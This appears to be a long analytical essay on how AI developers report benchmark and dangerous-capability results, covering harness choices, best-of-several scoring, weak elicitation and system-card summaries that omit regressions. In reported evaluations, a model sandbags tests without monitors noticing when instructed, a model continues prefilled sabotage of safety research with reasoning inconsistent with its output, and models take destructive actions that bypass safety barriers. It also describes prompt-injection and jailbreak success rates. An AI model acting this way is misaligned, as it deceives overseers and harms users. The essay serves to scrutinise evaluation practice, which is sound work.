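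LeCun's account doesn't contradict Meta's denial, since a company can use a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the answers. He wasn't a neutral witness, because he was leaving to found his own company and had fallen out with Meta's management. But the Maverick rankings show the practice he described in at least one case. If Meta did this more widely, each score in the launch table could be correct even though no single model could achieve all of them.

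### The same model in a different harness

A developer can get a similar effect without changing the model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Changing only the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Epoch considered the harness the biggest single influence on the score.

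Both figures are far larger than the gaps that usually separate leading models. They also make it hard to interpret a failure to reproduce a published score. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on the same benchmark and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter concludes that OpenAI gamed the test, though he allows that its changes could perhaps be justified. A gap like this shows that the setups differed, but it takes more evidence to show that someone chose a setup because it gave a higher score.

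A rival's score can also be too low by accident. Many companies host the same openly available models, and some do it badly, for example by cutting answers short. Epoch tested GLM-4.6, one of these models, through 15 hosting services on a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored around 80 per cent on the best service and below 40 per cent on the worst. A developer that tested the model through a poor service could accurately report the score it got, but that score would be very misleading about the model's ability.

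### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent harness effect involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which built the games, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but its private reasoning disappears after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed memory features to keep the private reasoning between moves and condense older parts of the record when they grow too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

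| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored far higher with OpenAI's memory features and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The higher score also cost less to produce, about $18,800 compared with $26,100, so it was not simply the result of more computing.

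OpenAI's launch post says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its results table puts that figure beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Both comparison scores come from the Standard harness. A footnote explains that Astra ran with a different harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The footnote doesn't say that the other two models ran without those settings, or that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the harness they used.

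On equal terms, Astra scored 62.7 against 30.2 and 7.8. That is still a wide lead, which makes the table's choice of figures harder to understand. OpenAI also had good reason to know how much the harness mattered. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two features raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. If they also tripled Sol's score on the less public set, the fair figure to compare with 99.9 would be about 23.

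ARC Prize gives both of Astra's scores in its opening sentence and says which harness produced each. It says one measures how models compare under identical conditions and the other measures how well a model does with its maker's own tools. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels results by harness.

OpenAI and ARC Prize also gave readers different ideas of what the result meant. OpenAI quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who said that Astra had effectively reached human parity because it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The quotation doesn't mention that this result came from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize also calls the result a major milestone, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where Astra still fell well short.

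Some readers missed the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage compared 99.9 with 7.8 without mentioning the harness.

### Rivals, revisions and the best of several settings

A weak baseline also makes a model look better. On a test OpenAI built from software vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026, Astra scored 39.0 per cent, about seven times Sol's 5.5 per cent. According to a footnote, however, Sol's score was an artefact of a 300-turn limit, and Sol scored 11.5 per cent at similar settings with fewer interruptions. Astra's score is about 3.4 times that figure.

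Choosing between 5.5 and 11.5 isn't straightforward. TNW, citing a Fortune investigation, reports that OpenAI changed the figure to 11.5 after launch, then considered changing it back because the higher score used a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI altered five figures in total. Astra's reported hallucination rate (false statements on an internal test) went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. The reported maths score of a competitor, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8 to 78 and then to 83. Some of the changes helped Anthropic's models.

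According to a note in OpenAI's post, quoted in Fortune (2026), scores "are the maximum at any effort". Each figure is the best of several runs, as in the example of the ten versions. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness, choosing the best run adds at most 1.3 points to the score at maximum effort. Readers can't tell how much it adds to the other figures, because the table doesn't give the scores from the other runs.

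Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get higher scores, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". According to TNW, Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave a more ordinary explanation, which is that models, harnesses and grading all keep changing in the last hours before a launch. Outsiders can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right. Chen suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score, which would be useful in either case.

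### How much a four-point lead is worth

A confidence interval shows how far the chance selection of questions could have moved a score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, Wilson's method, a standard one, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 74 to 89 per cent. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true score.

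A rival model scores 87 out of 100, which is inside the first model's interval. The rival's interval runs from 79 to 92. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, so it is better to look at the difference between their scores. If the models took separate sets of questions, the rival's true lead could be anywhere from about −6 to +14 points. A four-point lead would need roughly 600 questions per model to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

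If both models answered the same 100 questions, the tester can ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. The evidence for the rival is strongest if it solved everything the first model solved and four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. That is weak evidence, and the same four-question lead would be even weaker evidence if the first model had solved any questions that the rival missed.

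A chart can hide all this. The rival's bar is about 5 per cent taller if the axis starts at zero, but more than twice as tall if it starts at 80, even though the numbers printed on top are the same. Accusations about charts are fairly common, and GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) mentions one against Elon Musk's company xAI over its Grok 3 model. Starting an axis above zero is sometimes the only way to make a real difference visible, but then the chart should also show the confidence intervals.

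The intervals account for the luck of which questions were asked, but not for the effect of the harness. They are also valid only if nobody picked the score for being high. If 83 was the best of ten attempts, the whole range from 74 to 89 is probably too high. Readers also can't calculate an interval without the number of questions. Astra's system card doesn't give that number for the hallucination test, as Reuel and Hardy told Fortune.

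### When a tuned setup is a fair test

Developers have a good case for using their own harness. OpenAI explained in its July post that the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. A score measured without those features is a poor guide to what a competent customer would get. With them, Sol also used a sixth as many output tokens, the units of text customers pay for.

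François Chollet, the benchmark's co-founder, accepted much of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He recognised that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but found that acceptable if the settings and the cost are "clearly reported".

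His rule is sensible, though some cases are hard to classify under it. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI prints the instruction in a footnote and says that it resembles one in Codex and that nobody had optimised it for the test. The instruction might still raise Astra's score on a benchmark that rewards tidy code, and OpenAI doesn't give a score without it.

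Comparisons between companies are harder to defend, because a skilled customer would tune a rival's model as well. TNW reports that the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3, up from 30.2 per cent. If Nvidia designed the harness for these games, Chollet's rule would exclude it. Even so, someone choosing between the two models should not expect a gap of 99.9 to 30.2 after a good engineer has worked on both.

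A tuned score is therefore honest as a claim about one product, provided the label is next to the number. For Astra, two or three sentences would have been enough:

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's memory settings, which any API customer can use. This was the best of its scores at six effort levels, and the lowest was 96.7. On the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7, compared with 30.2 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

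A developer that also tried several versions of the model would need to say how many, and whether it retested the best-scoring one on new questions. Much of this information is easy to provide because the developer already has it, but *Evaluation Cards* found that most published results lack even the basic settings. The label matters just as much for a dangerous-capability test, where a tuned harness and repeated attempts give the more cautious result and leaving them out would make the model look safer.

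## How can a high score on a dangerous-capability test be presented as reassuring?

Suppose a model scores 45 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virus experiments, and trained virologists average 30 per cent. The model is then better than the experts at a skill that someone making a biological weapon would need. But 45 per cent sounds like a fail, and the developer could print it without the experts' average, beside the sentence "the model did not reach our threshold for biological risk".

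To argue from a test that a model is safe, a developer has to measure the model's score and compare it with a baseline, usually the score of human experts. It then has to set a threshold, for instance by arguing that a model scoring well below the experts couldn't help a novice much. If the model is below the threshold, the developer can claim that it doesn't need stronger safeguards. The argument fails if the test understates what the model can do, if there is no baseline, if the developer hasn't said where the threshold lies, or if a model below the threshold could still do serious harm.

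Many of these tests can only rule out danger. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that its multiple-choice biology questions cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that can't answer them is therefore unlikely to be dangerous, but one that can might still be harmless, because making a weapon takes much more than book knowledge. So a high score doesn't prove danger, but the developer loses the reassurance a low score would have given and needs other evidence.

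### Stein-Perlman's critique

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in June 2025 that companies mostly don't supply that evidence. His post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, covers reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint is that the companies publish results that often look strong and don't explain why those results indicate safety.

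OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would cross its High threshold. It published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. It said the first was "reaching saturation", meaning scores were getting too high for the test to reveal further progress. Its models matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain what kept o3 below the threshold, or what result would have put it above.

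OpenAI's hacking results had the same gap. The company said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. But its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of them without internet access. Readers need to know what score OpenAI would consider sufficient.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its threshold for weapons-related help because the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". This is stricter than Google's own definition of the threshold, which is that a model can "significantly assist" someone with few resources, leading to a substantial increase in their ability to cause mass casualties. A model could give significant help without completely enabling progress through any stage. The same model card states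 that Gemini 2.5 Pro potentially lowers barriers at several stages, so the choice of standard could affect the conclusion.

Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It gave thresholds for many individual tests, but Stein-Perlman found that it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones determined its conclusion. Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which is little reassurance because a less capable model can still be dangerous.

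Anthropic reported that Opus 4 solved two of four network hacking challenges, compared with none for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. For three larger simulated networks, it wrote only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. It is odd that Anthropic left out Opus 4's scores on these larger networks, because it had called both groups of tests key indicators of catastrophic risk.

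Stein-Perlman's criticism is mainly that reasons are missing. He doesn't show that any of these models was over its threshold, and he accepts that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety. He also says he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation, because outsiders don't have enough information for a systematic study.

### The saturated test

In one footnote, Stein-Perlman discusses LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that it considered its version of the test saturated and "no longer consider[ed] it a valid rule-out evaluation". In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic gave results on the test again and said that the models were below the threshold. According to Stein-Perlman, it neither repeated the warning nor mentioned having made it.

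Anthropic may have changed its mind about the test. But someone who read only the Claude 4 report would have found "below the threshold" reassuring, though they would have given it almost no weight if they had read both reports.

### Adding the human scores

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three companies' reports with a checklist for reporting such tests. Its case studies show how much a missing detail can change a reader's interpretation of a result.

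Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with older Gemini models on six sets of biology and chemistry questions. The new model did better on every set, which looks like ordinary progress. Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from the research papers behind the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three sets, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs.

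One of the six comparisons is uneven: on the virology questions, the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did, which lowers the human score. The new chart still shows that the multiple-choice results gave little or no support to a claim of safety. It doesn't refute Google's conclusion, because Google relied heavily on open-ended questions that specialists graded.

The second case study also concerned the virology test. OpenAI gave o3 a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. Readers could easily have concluded that the risk had not grown. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

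The lower scores are more worrying because they show a nine-point improvement that didn't show up in the easier format, perhaps because both models were near the highest score it allowed. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI picked the format because of the result it gave. A warning that scores in the easier format might have reached their ceiling would still have helped.

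### One attempt or ten

The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. With *p* = 0.15 and *k* = 10, that chance is 0.85^10, or about 0.20, so the model succeeds at least once about 80 per cent of the time.

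The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and applying it to a whole test also assumes that all the tasks are equally hard. Neither is usually true. A model that scores 15 per cent with one attempt could do much worse than 80 per cent with ten:

| Where the 15 per cent comes from | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 15% chance | 15% | 80% |
| Half the tasks have a 30% chance, half have none | 15% | 49% |
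| The model always solves 15 tasks in 100 and never the others | 15% | 15% |

The single-attempt score can't tell these cases apart, so a tester has to run the extra attempts.

Whether a model's success rate on one attempt or over several is more relevant depends on the danger. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked and can try again, unless the failed attempt alerts the defenders. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols may not be able to tell which is correct, and testing each could take weeks. A company that uses AI for research can often run ten attempts and keep the best. Stein-Perlman therefore criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt on tests of AI research. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten because it thought a model with a 10 per cent success rate could probably be improved easily.

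### DeepMind's corrected score

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's AI research ability only with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that each take a skilled person several hours. Stein-Perlman says the company first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Google's own documents support most of this. The first version of the model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), dated 16 April, had no section on dangerous capabilities, so the 0.15 cannot have come from there. The 9 May version gives an average score of 0.73. In a short update note, Google says it "corrected" the chart and the key result and "recalculated using METR's methodology". The note omits the old figure and the number of attempts, so a new reader couldn't tell that the score had risen almost fivefold.

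The formula doesn't apply directly to this jump, though it resembles the formula's step from 15 to 80 per cent, because RE-Bench measures how much progress a model makes. A score of 1 matches a good solution written by a human. A model that scores 0 on nine attempts and 1 on the tenth has an average of 0.1 and a best score of 1. The average also covers only five of the seven problems, because Google left out two that needed internet access.

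The text around the number hardly changed. The May card still says Gemini 2.5 Pro achieves roughly 10 to 30 per cent of expert performance on average, and Google still concludes from this "poor median performance" that the model probably couldn't speed up AI research much. The card acknowledges that the best attempts sometimes beat the human-written solution, and anyone who can pick the best attempt gets a score closer to 0.73. Typical performance is relevant to whether the model could speed up research, but Google didn't explain why its conclusion should rest on the median.

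### Weak elicitation

A test can also make a model look weak if the tester didn't give it a fair chance. Meta's hacking tests are the most extreme example. Meta concluded from low scores that language models were far from dangerous hackers. Other researchers then reran the tests, letting the models reason step by step and use tools. Stein-Perlman reports that the score on one group of tests rose from 5 to 100 per cent.

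He adds that the model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's conclusion may therefore have been right, but its tests didn't support it. A determined attacker would have let the model reason and use tools, so the 5 per cent score came from a way of using it that posed no threat.

Anthropic's RE-Bench results are harder to interpret. On part of the test, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the predecessor. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. Anthropic said only that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. The scoring method may also explain the gap, since DeepMind's correction, which switched to METR's method, changed its result by even more. Either way, the reported gain of 0.03 between the two Claude models was much smaller than the 0.30 gap between Anthropic's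 and METR's scores for the same model, and Anthropic's report did not show how large that gap was.

### Results before and after safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch some of what gets through. They can test a model without these safeguards to learn what it can do, or with them to learn what an ordinary user could get from it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish both results.

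As in the Cybench runs, a low score with safeguards may only reflect refusals, which someone could get around with a jailbreak prompt or by stealing the model and retraining it. Without safeguards, a high score may make a well-protected product look more dangerous than it is, and a low score may leave faulty safeguards unnoticed, which will matter once the company relies on them for a stronger model.

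Bowen and colleagues set out what each combination would mean:

| | Refuses dangerous requests | Complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe, even if anyone can download the model | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe on the company's own servers, but not as a download | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

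In a shorter article, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the same researchers tried this on four models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70 and 75 per cent on chemistry questions related to weapons. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. Knowledge scores alone would have made o1 look about equal to GPT-4o, and refusal rates alone would have made it look similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also complied with fewer than 15 per cent of the requests but got only 45 per cent of the chemistry questions right.

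This was a demonstration, not a full safety test. The researchers had no access to model versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They describe their cut-offs for high risk as arbitrary.

In Bowen and colleagues' early 2025 survey of company reports, OpenAI's report on o1 was the best example of both kinds of result. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of Claude for its weapons tests but didn't say how often it still refused. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, although customers could easily remove them by retraining the model on data of their choice. Meta's tests of Llama 3.1 "without guardrails" still produced refusals.

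For some later models, the distinction is between two real products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking. A reassuring result for Fable would not necessarily hold for someone with access to Mythos.

### How developers defend their reports

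Developers can reply that no single test is enough to determine whether a model is dangerous, so a fixed pass mark would be falsely precise. Specialists weigh many results together, including unscored conversations with the model. Anthropic has moved further toward this approach. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of its Claude Mythos Preview report, describes a new policy that puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk.

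Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons for relying on overall judgement. But this also makes it easy to explain away any awkward result after seeing it. None of the three reports they examined stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance a set of results that would indicate higher risk, without committing to apply it mechanically. That seems a fair compromise, since a company that can recognise dangerous results should be able to describe roughly what they would look like.

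Google did part of this for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It set internal warning levels "significantly below" its real thresholds to leave a margin of safety. It also plainly disclosed that the model had reached the warning level for help with cyberattacks, and that it was testing more often and speeding up work on its safeguards as a result. But Google didn't say where the warning level was, so outsiders couldn't tell how close the model had come to the real threshold.

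Security is a better reason for withholding some details than others. A sample question about a dangerous virus or an exact account of how testers got the best answers out of a model could help an attacker. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive parts and letting an outside organisation see the rest. Anthropic has done something similar for AI research risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists non-public evidence that Anthropic shared with METR, including an internal review and results from monitoring its own research. But a human baseline that has already been published gives an attacker nothing new, so security can't explain why Google left it out.

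Developers can also apply strong safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI did much the same in August 2026, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model.

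This is the most convincing reply, because a company that already has the safeguards in place doesn't need the test to prove that they are unnecessary. The reply doesn't cover models that a company releases without those safeguards, such as Sonnet 4 in 2025. It also means readers have to ask whether the safeguards work and whether the model has reached the next threshold.

### The reports of 2026

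OpenAI's reporting on GPT-6 Astra avoids several of the faults that Stein-Perlman described. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states plainly that the model meets the threshold. But the conditions are described only in words, so readers can't tell which test score would correspond to them.

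The reassurance in the Astra card comes from the safeguards, and the number of attempts matters here too. For jailbreaks, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists all of an attacker's attempts, which is the right measure against a persistent attacker. For hidden instructions, such as text on a web page meant to take control of an AI agent, the card reports average resistance per query, which rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent.

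If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 19 per cent chance of at least one success at the new rate, down from 98 per cent at the old one. That is a large improvement, but a 19 per cent chance of a successful attack is much less reassuring than a score of 99.79 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI runs additional monitoring on its products, so the true risk could be quite different.

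OpenAI also dropped two older tests of hidden instructions, explaining that recent models had saturated them. The Claude 4 report lacked this kind of explanation.

Another finding in the card makes future low scores harder to trust. When OpenAI instructed Astra to deliberately do badly on tests, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions and that it breaks safety rules less often overall than its predecessor. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use even when it didn't say so. In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this still had little effect on the model's results, but he expected later models to get better at recognizing tests.

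Anthropic still relies on comparisons between its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 concludes that the model doesn't reach the threshold for automated AI research because it is less capable than Claude Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model doesn't go beyond the company's most capable one. This reasoning is sounder than the argument about Sonnet 4 if Anthropic had good evidence that the stronger model was below the threshold. It greatly reduces the testing needed, but any mistake about the strongest model carries over to all the others.

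*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review published in September 2026, examines Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to create a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic already treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so only this higher threshold, CB-2, was in question. The reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't reach it, but they found that the conclusion depended mostly on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

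The reviewers also suspect weak elicitation on a task about designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the resources, but this is a rough figure. At the wages they cite, two to three hours of a specialist's time costs $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, not counting the computer hardware the model also received. Publishing scores at several token limits would show whether the token limit held the model back.

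Anthropic had let outside organisations examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks, including autonomous behaviour. The reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had done the same for chemical and biological weapons, where its conclusion depended most on private judgement.

The performance table on Google DeepMind's Gemini page compares Gemini 4 Argon with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on general ability, coding and computer use. On one of the computer-use tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 87.2 per cent and Argon scores 74.7. These scores measure ordinary capability and have no danger threshold, so they can't show that either model is safe.

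## How do safety regressions get lost between a report and its summary?

A developer can publish every unfavourable result and still leave most readers with too good an impression, because few people read a whole report. The system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected average about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long, with a two-page executive summary.

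Checking a summary like this takes two passes. In the first, a reader finds the result behind each factual claim in the summary and compares the wording, test conditions and choice of baseline. In the second, the reader starts from the body of the report, lists every result that got worse, every test that broke down and every reservation from an outside tester, and notes whether each is stated, softened or missing in the summary. The second pass usually finds more, because a summary that contains only true claims will pass the first even if it leaves out bad results.

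A long card contains hundreds of comparisons, and some will look worse by chance, so an omission matters only if it would change a reader's decision. It's reasonable to expect a summary that gives the best result on a topic to give the worst one too.

### Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic mostly compares Mythos 5 with the earlier models Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use.

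| Topic | Anthropic's summary | Results in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | "Some regressions", largely dealt with on claude.ai | Appropriate responses in 54% of long test conversations, against 61% for Opus 4.8 and 70% for Mythos Preview |
| Hidden instructions | Broadly comparable to both earlier models | Browser attacks succeeded in 6.5% of attempts, against 0.5% and 2.0% |
| Malicious coding requests | Between the two on coding safety tests | Refused 90.3%, against 95.2% and 95.4% |
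| Destructive actions | The model "sometimes still" takes them | More often than Opus 4.8, and with larger effects |
| Sabotage of safety research | Not mentioned | Continued it in 14% of cases, against 1% and 2% |
| Hacking safeguards | "Extremely difficult" to break, though not impossible | AISI got forbidden answers to single questions within hours |
| Automating AI research | METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion | METR's tasks could not put an upper limit on the model's ability |
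| Alignment risk | "Low" | "Very low" |

On suicide and self-harm, the summary is fairly good. Anthropic admits the regression and says that changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on claude.ai, largely fixed it. With that prompt, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96 per cent of the long test conversations, compared with 85 per cent for Opus 4.8. Without it, Fable 5 did so in 58 per cent. Companies that build products on Anthropic's API don't get the prompt automatically. One making a counselling app would need these figures and Anthropic's advice to add similar safeguards, but that advice appears only in the body of the card.

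The paragraph on AI agents is worse. Anthropic reports four sets of tests for prompt injection (attacks that use hidden instructions): a benchmark from the company Gray Swan, and separate attacks on coding, general computer use and web browsing. In the summary, Anthropic mentions a record result on the benchmark and scores between those of the two earlier models on coding and computer use. It leaves out browsing, the only set on which Mythos 5 did worse than both earlier models.

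With the safeguards then in use, at least one browser attack succeeded in 25 of 129 test scenarios, compared with five for Opus 4.8. In response, Anthropic developed new safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, but it had not yet deployed them when it published the card. Someone deciding that week whether to let Claude browse the web while logged in to their email would have wanted to know this, and one sentence could have covered both the regression and the planned fix.

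The claim about coding is true of prompt injection but not of openly malicious requests, which Mythos 5 refused less often than either earlier model. In the body of the report, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 complied "slightly more frequently", but its rate of 9.75 per cent was roughly double Opus 4.8's 4.76 per cent. Mythos 5 also helped with legitimate security work more often, at 99.6 per cent compared with 94.8, so it may refuse less often in general.

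The word "still" in the claim about destructive actions suggests that nothing had changed, but in the body of the report Anthropic calls the result an apparent regression. Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to bypass safety barriers and go beyond what the user had asked for, and its destructive actions more often affected shared databases. Destructive actions were rare, at 1 to 2 per cent of sessions, even though Anthropic built the test from cases in which Claude models had already misbehaved.

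The summary also omits that Anthropic's automated research tasks could no longer rule out the ability to speed up AI research dramatically, because Mythos 5 passed the thresholds for top human performance on all but one of them. Anthropic used to rely on these tasks, but now relies mainly on its own staff's experience of working with the model. METR thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information. The summary's phrase "consistent with this conclusion" is accurate, but it makes the evidence sound stronger than it was.

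In one case, though, the summary is less reassuring than the body. Anthropic calls the risk from misaligned behaviour "low" in the summary but "very low" twice in the body. This may just be loose wording, but the difference became important three months later.

### Simula's criticism

In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models themselves. They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use.

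Simula's main criticism of the safety reporting is that Anthropic discloses regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula gives three examples. The self-harm example is unfair to the summary, which states the regression openly. The prompt injection example is right about web browsing, though Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the other three tests after repeated attacks.

In the third example, AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. AISI used a technique called prefilling, in which it gave the models a record of their own supposed earlier actions, including sabotage, and checked whether they carried on. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 14 per cent of cases, Mythos Preview in 2 per cent, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in 1 per cent each. When AISI gave Mythos 5 similar work without the prefilled sabotage, it never compromised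 the research.

Simula's article gives the correct ratio but leaves out the prefilling, so its readers could easily conclude that Mythos 5 sabotages research unprompted. Because an omission like this can make a model look worse than the evidence does, critics' summaries need the same check as developers' summaries.

AISI still considered the increase noteworthy because a model in real use might start doing something harmful after misunderstanding the user, then continue once the misunderstanding became clear. When Mythos 5 continued sabotage from a record that included reasoning, its reasoning was inconsistent with its visible output 69 per cent of the time, which AISI counted as covert behaviour. The figure was about the same for Mythos Preview but zero for Opus 4.8. AISI was unsure what these results meant for real use.

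Anthropic reports this finding less fully at each step from the body to the launch announcement. The alignment chapter includes AISI's conclusions, with the 14 per cent figure. About 30 pages earlier, that chapter's list of key findings describes the result as a greater readiness to continue prefilled misbehaviour, which Anthropic does not consider "fully novel or actively dangerous". The executive summary has only a general statement that Mythos 5 is roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

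The last two statements are based on a broad automated audit of about 2,900 test sessions per model, and they may well be fair as averages. But readers can't learn from them that Mythos 5 did many times worse than Opus 4.8 on one outside test.

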